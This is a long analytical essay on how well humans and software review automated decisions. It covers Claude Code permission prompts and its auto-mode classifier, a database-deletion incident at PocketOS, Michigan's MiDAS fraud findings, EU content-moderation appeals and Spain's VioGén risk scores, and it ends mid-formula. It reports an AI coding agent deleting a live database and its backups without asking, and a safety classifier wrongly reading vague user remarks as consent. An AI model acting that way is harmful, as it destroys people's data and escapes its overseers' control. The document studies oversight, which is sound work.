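Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

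However, a 97 per cent approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, just as the Durham officers' agreement with their risk scores was weak evidence of bias. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approved 713 of the 720 requests in the example above, or 99 per cent. The share of errors that reviewers catch is more informative, and Anthropic measured it by deliberately planting an error.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, the AI model that now reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers stopped six that the classifier would have allowed. Testers refused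 about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop could be because the people who click fastest get through the most prompts, so they make up more of the late group.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a stake in the result. People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Yan's figures imply that participants who approved each action separately stopped about 60 per cent of the overreaching ones. But they saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which should have been refused, while programmers see hundreds, very few of them dangerous. Rare targets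 are easier to miss, as in cancer screening.

The classifier sometimes blocks harmless commands and sometimes lets dangerous ones through. It works in two stages: a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real commands from its own staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless commands, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the slower check raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could plausibly lie between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has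 not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

| Reviewer | What there was to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | One clearly dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Claude Code classifier (Anthropic) | The same commands | 89% |
| Claude Code classifier, earlier version (Anthropic) | 52 real actions that went too far | 83% |
| Codex reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic actions that went too far | 90.3% |
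| People approving each action (Yan) | 7 overreaching actions among 18 | About 60% |
| Automated review (Yan) | The same 7 actions | About 54% |

The rows come from different tests, so only rows that share a set of actions can be compared. Anthropic found a very large advantage for the classifier, but in Yan's experiment people did about as well as automated review. The case for replacing the human reviewer therefore depends heavily on how poorly people review after their fiftieth prompt, and less on whether the software is better in general.

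Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, the company's name for review by the classifier. This is limited evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model did the grading.

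### Inattention or supervision?

Experienced Claude Code users rely less on manual approval and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 per cent. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5 per cent to around 9 per cent, where a turn is the work the agent does after a user's message. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving every step. This amounts to a switch from review before action to override.

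Surveys provide some support. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57 per cent of 203 developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which would be a sensible use of limited attention.

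The rise in interruptions also has more ordinary explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each step. Users who have turned the prompts off can't redirect the agent by refusing one, so some interruptions replace refusals. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

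People interrupt coding agents mainly to keep the work on course. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17 per cent, was that the agent was slow or doing too much. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A programmer can be good at correcting an agent's work and still approve a command that wipes a disk.

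Wu and colleagues found that 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code also often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not make up for it with extra safeguards, and those who knew of security incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. These findings are self-reported and the sample does not represent all developers, though people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

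Most likely, users do pay less attention to prompts over time but largely keep paying attention to the work itself. Usage figures are not enough to test this, because they average over commands that are nearly all harmless. In a better test, researchers would plant dangerous-looking but harmless commands in the real projects of users who had agreed to take part, and would count a catch whether the user refused the command or interrupted in time. The catch rate should hold steady or rise with experience if users move sensibly from approval to supervision, and fall if they stop paying attention. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time, on tasks of similar difficulty.

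Ordinary logs could also help show whether users are paying attention. If they are, the logs should show them spending longer on riskier prompts, refusing more of them, and interrupting the agent before it takes a damaging step. Interrupting in time is hard when a system moves fast, as a self-driving car does.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) recounts that the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Without asking, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live customer database and, according to TechSpot's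 *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

Override could hardly have helped, since someone watching the screen would have had to understand a single request and cancel it within seconds. Review before action might have helped if the prompt had made clear that the volume contained live data. A reviewer could easily have approved a prompt that showed only a line of code with the volume's identification number.

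The account by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab shows how much reversibility depends on the surrounding system. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its request through the programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

Railway eventually recovered the data, although Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway's first messages had suggested this was impossible. PocketOS could not count on the deletion being reversible when it had to decide what to do, so it started to rebuild its records by hand. The recovery also could not undo the outage.

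Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of agent actions on its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If software could reliably identify those actions, a person would need to approve 8 in 1,000, which could be few enough to review carefully. But the estimate comes from an AI model that classified each action using the context available to it, which may not include the facts that matter. At PocketOS, those were Railway's settings and the location of the backups. TechSpot reports that Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, put more weight on these surrounding systems than on the model's behaviour. He pointed to the missing confirmation step, the backups stored beside the live data, and access credentials that worked across environments. Fixing those problems would protect a company even if nobody read the prompts.

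### Tiers, plans and time-outs

Sorting actions by risk lets people save their attention for those that could do lasting damage. As Anthropic describes auto mode, reading and searching files needs no approval because it changes nothing. Edits inside the project need none either, because programmers can inspect and undo them with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the classifier. Anthropic later added actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. For major changes to live systems, the company still advises people to review the agent's actions.

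The weak point of tiered prompts is sorting actions by risk. A scheme that treated all work in a staging environment as low-risk would have put the PocketOS deletion in the wrong tier. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action is reversible. They also warn against learning the tiers from a user's past approvals, which may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Asking users to set the tiers in advance did not work well in Yan's experiment. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. This group stopped about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60 per cent for people who had no rules and approved each action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants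 had personally approved 133.

Another approach is for the user to approve a plan instead of each step. The agent describes what it intends to do and, if the user accepts, works without further prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans rather than approving them automatically. Many of those rejections may concern the design of the software rather than safety.

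Reviewing an agent's plan can prevent mistakes only if someone reads the plan before it is applied. Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live system of a course website, including years of data, while using Claude Code to update another site. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the software had the wrong information about what was safe to delete. Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems that first lists its planned changes and then applies them in a separate step. He let the agent run both steps without checking the list himself. A commenter in the discussion thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026) noted that the two steps are separate so that users can check the plan before applying it. Grigorev later recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff.

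Someone also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a prompt. If the action proceeds when time runs out, the prompt is an override, as with the bank's refusal letters. If the agent waits indefinitely, no unapproved action takes effect, but an overnight job may stall on its first harmless request.

Anthropic's auto mode uses a stop of this kind as a fallback. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and asks the user to decide. If no user is present, the program ends the session. Railway's 48-hour delay puts the time-out after the decision, so a deletion becomes final unless someone objects within that time. Two days would have been ample for PocketOS, whose customers depended on the database every day, but a company might not notice that a rarely used archive was missing until much later.

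### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Auto mode removes most prompts, and so most of a user's chances to practise judging commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents gradually destroys the abilities that oversight requires.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval becomes routine because the user of an agent has to pursue a goal while checking a fast stream of plans, commands and results. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice at the task and loses track of the details. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train their models accordingly,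 tired users will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which further weakens the next review.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers. Software could ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, although the heart-sound experiment found no overall benefit from judging first. It could also group related changes for review and automatically check whatever needs no human judgment. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the task without AI, and assign reviews to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. Planting errors and recording review times could show when attention is slipping, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it.

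Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving too fast for habits to catch up. The second is that clearer explanations and better logs would solve the problem. They reply that these help but still rely on reviewers' fading attention, and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long shift. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They consider this unproven, and point out that training on the approvals of tired reviewers could make models worse.

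Anthropic raises a different objection to the common response of requiring human approval for every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The test with paid testers supports that, and Mitchell and colleagues do not ask for approval of everything either. The two disagree about what people need once the routine prompts are gone. Anthropic emphasises a clear view of what the agent is doing and an easy way to interrupt it. Mitchell and colleagues consider that too little, because a person who has lost the skill will not know when to interrupt.

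The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lost skill. In Anthropic's test, the catch rate fell within a single session, and a break might restore it. Skills fade over months or years, and much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite on this comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Long-term skill loss among programmers who supervise agents is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly yet. If it happens, it will do harm where auto mode still relies on people: when the classifier has blocked the agent several times in a row, and when a change to a live system needs careful human review.

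## Fraud findings in Michigan, reviewed after the penalties

Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to search for unemployment-benefit fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS issued fraud findings against tens of thousands of people and began collecting penalties from them, in most cases before anyone had examined the file. State employees re-examined nearly all of these findings in 2016 and 2017 and reversed about 70 per cent.

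MiDAS followed rules, called logic trees, that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had written, rather than learning from data. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) notes that a state report described the system as designed to work without human intervention. The case is useful because the state later had people check almost all of the system's decisions, which few organisations do.

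### From a wage record to a garnished wage

Five claimants sued over the system, and in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the earnings claimants had reported, and flagged any mismatch.

Many mismatches were artificial. Employers often reported wages quarterly, while claimants reported weekly. According to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system spread a quarter's income evenly over every week. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no income for the remaining eight. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden eight weeks of work.

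MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper, and missing the deadline counted as intentional fraud under the rules. Some answers also triggered a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

After a finding, the system issued notices demanding repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they did not, MiDAS sent a demand with interest and intercepted their tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages. The notice issued to one of the five, Khadija Cole, listed wages of $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency demanded $4,706 and a penalty of $18,824. Cole testified that she first learned of the finding around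 the summer of 2016, more than a year later, from a mailed statement of debt.

By the default test, this was review after action, because the finding became final and the state took the money if nobody acted. The claimant was the person most likely to start a review, but often did not know there was a finding to review. MiDAS posted many notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and some paper notices went to old addresses. The system also searched claims going back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The notices did not mention that claimants could appeal late if they had a good reason.

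Employees who dealt with the consequences could do little about them. Debra Singleton, who led the collection of overpayments, testified that she had no power to stop it. Her unit told callers who questioned a finding to hang up and call customer service.

A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended a different design, in which MiDAS would propose a decision and an examiner would review it. This would have been review before action, but biased toward the system's proposal, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

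### Three reversal rates

The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, ordered this after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later *Cahoo* ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93 per cent error rate, comes from the first large review. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that in December 2016 the agency announced it had re-examined 22,427 cases and overturned 93 per cent of them. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the count as 20,965. The Associated Press (2017) confirms that the computer alone had handled these cases. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal ruling,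 credits the review to the state's Auditor General, but the agency's spokesman described it as the agency's own work with the US Department of Labor.

The agency published totals for the whole period in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Findings re-examined | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first large review | 22,427 | 93% |
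| Computer alone, whole period | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Whole period, both kinds | 62,784 | About 70% |

The 85 per cent figure is the better estimate for the fully automated findings, because it covers nearly twice as many cases. If the larger total includes the cases from the first review, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining 17,768 findings.

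A reversal meant only that the fraud finding was wrong. According to the agency, in most reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay it, but without a penalty of up to four times the sum.

The agency also reversed some findings for lack of proof. The Department of Labor disallowed the averaging of wages, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. A few of these claimants may still have committed fraud.

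### Did the investigators help?

Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so the referred cases may have been different from the start. We therefore cannot tell from the gap between 85 and 44 per cent how much having a person involved helped.

The review also left out any claimants the investigators had cleared, because they had no fraud finding to re-examine. The published figures therefore don't show how many wrong accusations the investigators caught. Suppose they received the same mixture as the computer handled alone, with 85 wrong accusations in every hundred. If they upheld all the correct ones, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 wrong ones, or 86 per cent, to end up with findings that were 44 per cent wrong. But if only 44 per cent of the accusations they received were wrong, they may have caught none.

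People may have done even less than "referred to an investigator" suggests. Staff who made fraud determinations applied the same logic trees as the software. In Cole's two cases, employees opened the files, and MiDAS then moved each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. An agency witness said an examiner made the findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the log shows that the system made the changes automatically between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

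By May 2017, the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of those reversals to averaging quarterly wages. An investigator who accepted the averaged figures would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer, however carefully they read the file. These investigators needed weekly wage records, which were often not in the file, whereas a doctor given a misleading AI score can still look at the mammogram.

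### Refunds after bankruptcy

Review could come too late even for a claimant who appealed on time. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested within the deadline. The office that hears appeals sent the case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund on 16 June 2015. On 30 September the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money, at least 15 weeks after seizing it.

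Most of the others waited much longer. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the governor's office argued state law barred it from reviewing cases more than a year old, which the US Department of Labor disputed. By December 2016 the agency was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people. By August 2017 the refunds had grown to $20.8 million, and the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017).

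The refunds understate how many people the findings affected. In the May 2017 count, the agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent of reversed cases. In the others, it had often never collected the penalty, but the claimants had still lived for years with a fraud finding and sometimes a large debt.

Patti Jo Cahoo had such a debt. In May 2015 the agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of its emails, and said she learned the full amount from her credit report. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, and the court discharged her debts in January 2017. The agency issued a new decision on her fraud case less than three weeks later, too late to keep her out of bankruptcy. Lawyers for claimants said many of their clients would never apply for benefits again, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

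How reversible a decision is therefore depends on what the person had to do while it stood. The state could return a seized tax refund in full at any time, but it could not undo the months a household spent without the money. If the household borrowed at high interest or fell behind on rent, the harm kept growing after the seizure. Returning the money after a week repairs most of the damage, but returning it after two years repairs much less.

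Some people also lost their legal claims because of the delay. Bauserman filed a class action in September 2015, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded those who had lost money earliest, according to the attorney general's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the class had about 3,200 members and quotes their lawyer, Michael Pitt, as saying that all of them would recover more than they had lost. In July 2024 the agency was still asking claimants to return signed forms or risk losing their payment, according to *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release by Aug. 19* (2024).

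A court can compensate people for such losses, but the state could have prevented many of them at little cost by checking cases before collecting. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court noted that the four remaining claimants lost no money until the state collected from them, months or years after the fraud findings. The court counted this delay in favour of the two agency supervisors still being sued, because it gave claimants time to appeal, and granted the supervisors immunity. The delay also meant that an employee could have examined each file before the first seizure without holding up any benefit payments.

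The agency partly adopted this approach. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a 2017 agreement under which the agency would continue to hold off collection while an appeal was pending and would send notices by post as well as email. Like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, this pause makes an error easier to correct if someone notices it in time.

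The problem of collecting before review returned during the pandemic. More than 23,000 people say the agency wrongly asked them to repay benefits before deciding whether their protests or appeals were on time, according to *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025). A preliminary settlement would pay them an average of just over $1,400 each.

### Complaints about content moderation

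The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires all but the smallest online platforms to review their decisions on request. A platform may let software remove a post or suspend an account with no human involvement. It must then tell the user why, whether it used automation, and how to contest the decision.

Article 20 of the Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. If a complaint shows that the decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone.

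Article 20 addresses two faults in the Michigan system by giving users an explanation of the decision and six months to respond instead of 30 days. But the platform's decision normally stands while the complaint is pending. A month's delay in restoring a holiday photo does little harm, but a post about a protest may be worthless by the next day, and a shop whose account is suspended for a month loses that month's sales.

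The rule on staff is also weaker than it appears, because staff could supervise decisions without reading every complaint from the beginning. Software could sort the complaints and propose answers for staff to approve quickly. Staff would then risk approving answers without paying attention, as programmers do with permission prompts.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. The Act also requires them to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These figures have to be separate because a reversal rate covers only contested decisions.

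Suppose a platform removes a million posts in a month, and 20,000 of the removals are wrong. One in ten of the users affected by a wrong removal complains, which makes 2,000 complaints. Another 3,000 complaints come from users whose posts did break the rules. If staff judge every complaint correctly, they reverse 2,000 of the 5,000 decisions they review. That is a reversal rate of 40 per cent, although only 2 per cent of all removals were wrong.

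The platform would publish the same figures if 200,000 removals were wrong, an error rate of 20 per cent, and only one in a hundred of those users complained. If staff decide the complaints correctly, at least 2,000 removals were wrong, but the figures set no useful upper limit. A falling number of complaints is also ambiguous, since the software may have improved or users may have given up complaining.

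The same confusion arose in Michigan. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a 92 per cent error rate for MiDAS, based on the fact that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. That figure is close to the 85 per cent in the later review, but nobody could have known this from the appeals. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 per cent of all the cases they heard, but that does not mean 41 per cent of all the agency's decisions were wrong.

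The agency points out that people often present facts at an appeal hearing that it did not have before. A reversal then shows that the outcome was wrong, but the original decision may have been reasonable given the information available.

The greatest weakness of appeals is that most findings are never appealed. Of the Michigan fraud findings that the agency counted, appeals resolved 4,955, or about 7 per cent, and 62,784 went unchallenged. Roughly 44,000 wrong findings stood until the state looked for them.

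An organisation can draw a random sample from all its decisions, whether or not anyone complained, and have people judge the cases afresh. If Michigan had sampled 100 fraud findings in the system's first months, it could have expected about 70 to be wrong, assuming the early findings resembled the rest. That sample would have been more than large enough to expose the fault. A platform should also sample posts that its software left up, because reviewing only removed posts does not show what harmful material the software missed.

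Reviewers of the sample need better information than the system had. Anyone who applied MiDAS's own rules to those hundred files would have confirmed nearly all of them. In the agency's later review, 15 per cent of reversals resulted from new information that staff got by contacting the claimant. Contacting claimants takes far longer than rereading files, but an organisation can do it for a hundred cases.

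A sample shows how common errors are, but it cannot replace appeals, because it does nothing for a person whose case was not selected. Appeals give that person a remedy and can reveal unusual errors.

### Finding the fault behind many cases

Review after action is better at finding faults in a system than at protecting the first people those faults harm. A reviewer with one file may see only a claimant whose reported earnings look wrong, but a reviewer with thousands can see the same averaged wages recur and trace them to a single rule. The agency can then change the rule and search for everyone it affected, including those who never appealed. In the 2017 agreement, the agency committed to obtaining wage records that matched wages to particular weeks.

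Some warning signs were visible without opening any case files. Penalties and interest from people accused of fraud went into a state fund, which grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The increase could have meant that the state was catching far more fraud or accusing far more innocent people, and reviewers could have found out which by checking a small random sample of cases.

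Someone must also have the authority to act on what a review finds. Stephen Geskey, who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice went unheeded. In September 2015, the Department of Labor warned that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations. The agency had already stopped automated determinations by then, but Moffett-Massey still disputed that federal rules prohibited them.

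Michigan has since changed its law so that a state employee must verify a fraud finding before the state imposes a penalty, as CSG had once suggested. The agency still needs to check a sample of the findings that its employees verify, because 44 per cent of the earlier findings that went to an investigator were also wrong.

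## Police officers who may change a computed risk score in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a standard form, and software called VioGén calculates a risk level from the answers. The officer may raise this level but not lower it. This is an example of override because the computed level determines what police protection she gets unless the officer raises it.

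Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007, everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 the police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that sets the current rules.

### From a report to a risk level

The form covers present and past violence, the aggressor, the woman, any children and aggravating circumstances. The 2019 version had 35 indicators, such as death threats or the use of a weapon, and the officer marked each as present or not present. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, describes the calculation. The software adds up the weights assigned to the indicators marked present and compares the total with fixed thresholds. In an earlier version of the form, a total of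 up to 9.4 meant no appreciable risk, up to 21.9 low risk, up to 34.7 medium risk, up to 45.3 high risk, and anything above that extreme risk.

The designers wanted the lowest group to include few women at real risk and the upper groups to include most of the serious cases. They also sized the groups to fit the resources for protection, so a "low" score partly reflects how many officers Spain has available. The software does not learn from results, and its thresholds do not change with use.

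Each level brings compulsory measures, which the police must apply at once.

| Level | Main police measures since 2025 | Routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safety advice; police tell the accused to stay reachable and ask him to hand in any licensed weapons | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Personal interview; occasional patrols at her home, workplace and children's schools | Within 30 days |
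| High | Frequent random checks on the aggressor's movements; request for an electronic tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive monitoring of the aggressor | Within 72 hours |

The step from low to medium risk matters most in practice, because patrols start at medium and most women are rated below it. In 2021, 87 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest of the five levels then in use, and fewer than 1 per cent were at high or extreme.

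### A change in one direction only

Under the 2025 protocol, an officer may raise the level at the end of any assessment if the woman needs better protection. In the first assessment, the reason must be a sign not covered by the form's indicators. For example, an officer could raise the level after seeing the accused waiting outside the police station, if no question covers this. An officer who thinks the form gives too little weight to a threat it already records has no clear ground for a change. The rule for later assessments is broader and also mentions professional observations and information from other institutions.

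The ban on lowering the level makes sense because a level that is too low may lead to a death, while one that is too high wastes police time and may burden the accused. But the ban also means that officers can use the override to correct only underestimates.

Officers also influence the level through their answers. In Baum and Laux's terms, the officer is a gate for the form, because there is no level without the form, and a switch for the result. The protocol lets officers fill in the form again as often as necessary, for up to 72 hours, until the file goes to court. This is meant to replace "don't know" answers with better information. But an officer who disagreed with the result could also revise a doubtful answer until the level changed, and a count of overrides would not include this.

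### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Eticas reports that officers keep the computed level in 95 per cent of cases, and takes this as evidence that they are handing the decision to the software. Eticas had no access to the system's code or data. It did not measure the figure itself but cites a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, which predates the revisions of 2016, 2019 and 2025.

The share of active cases at "no appreciable risk" fell from 68 per cent in 2015 to 45 per cent in 2021, and the share at medium risk rose from 6 to 12 per cent. Officers may now override the score less often than in 2014 if the newer forms catch cases that officers once had to raise themselves, or more often, for example because of better training. The audit elsewhere describes the figure as 95 per cent of officers, which would instead mean that a small group of officers made all the changes.

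### Women killed after a low score

In 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a Madrid resident, at low risk. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the police accepted the score and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. The 2025 protocol allows more than seven weeks between routine reassessments at the low level.

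According to ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, Eticas found that 71 women killed by current or former partners up to 2021 had risk scores of medium, low or negligible.

These deaths show that a low score does not mean a woman is safe, but they are weak evidence about how well the software ranks risk. Because 87 per cent of cases are at the two lowest levels, more than half of the killings would happen there even if women at medium risk or above were five times as likely to be killed. If the police guard a woman at extreme risk and she survives, the score may still have been right, because the protection may have saved her. Researchers cannot ethically withhold protection from a control group to test whether it did.

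An audit by Eticas describes a study in which VioGén's developers followed 3,907 women who had reported violence in late 2015. They tracked repeat violence until April 2016 and used the results to set the weights. Gemma Galdon Clavell of Eticas therefore overstated the problem when she told ABC News that the engineers never had data on what happened to women after they received a score. Eticas also objects, with better support, that most research on VioGén comes from people who helped build it or have ties to the ministry or the police.

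Other accounts are more favourable. The Star reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* calls its performance reasonable, but notes that few officers have training in gender violence and that some follow the result blindly.

An officer's override cannot help a woman who never contacts the police. Eticas examined 475 killings between 2009 and 2019 in the parts of Spain that use VioGén. The woman had previously reported the man in only 126 of them.

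Whether the override failed any of those 126 women depends on what the officer knew at the time. It failed if the officer saw a warning sign that the form did not cover and still left the risk level unchanged. But a more independent officer would not have saved a woman if nobody could have known she was in danger.

### The ministry's answer and the 2025 version

Spain's Ministerio del Interior maintains that officers make the decision. Its manual, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), describes the assessment as an aid to professional judgment. The ministry's 2025 order adds that the officer adopts the final assessment "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, drawing on the available information, knowledge and experience. In practice, officers can raise a computed level they consider too low, but they cannot lower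 one they disagree with as too high.

The revised version, VioGén-2, came into force on 30 June 2025. It removed the "no appreciable risk" level, leaving four. The ministry acknowledged that the name seemed not to match later events, since some women at this level were later assaulted, a few of them seriously. "Low" now means the risk faced by an average female victim, rather than by the general population. The new label is less likely to give an officer false reassurance, but women at the low level still do not get the patrols that start at medium.

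The override could also work better now that officers must tell the woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it, in a form that leaves a legal record. Of the 31 women Eticas interviewed, 35 per cent had never learned their level, and one thought the score set the distance for a restraining order. A woman who hears that she is at low risk, and why, can point out what the form missed. But unless the specialist officers bring the conversation forward, it takes place at the first follow-up assessment, when the first level has already been in force for some time.

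VioGén-2 kept the default and the ban on lowering the level. The Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) counts cases by the four new levels through October 2025, but case counts cannot show whether officers now correct more mistakes. There appears to be no published evaluation of the new version yet.

### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose officers raise the level in 5 per cent of cases. If e is again the error rate (here, levels that are too low), c the catch rate and f the share of adequate levels raised unnecessarily, the override rate is

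e × c + (1 − e) × f

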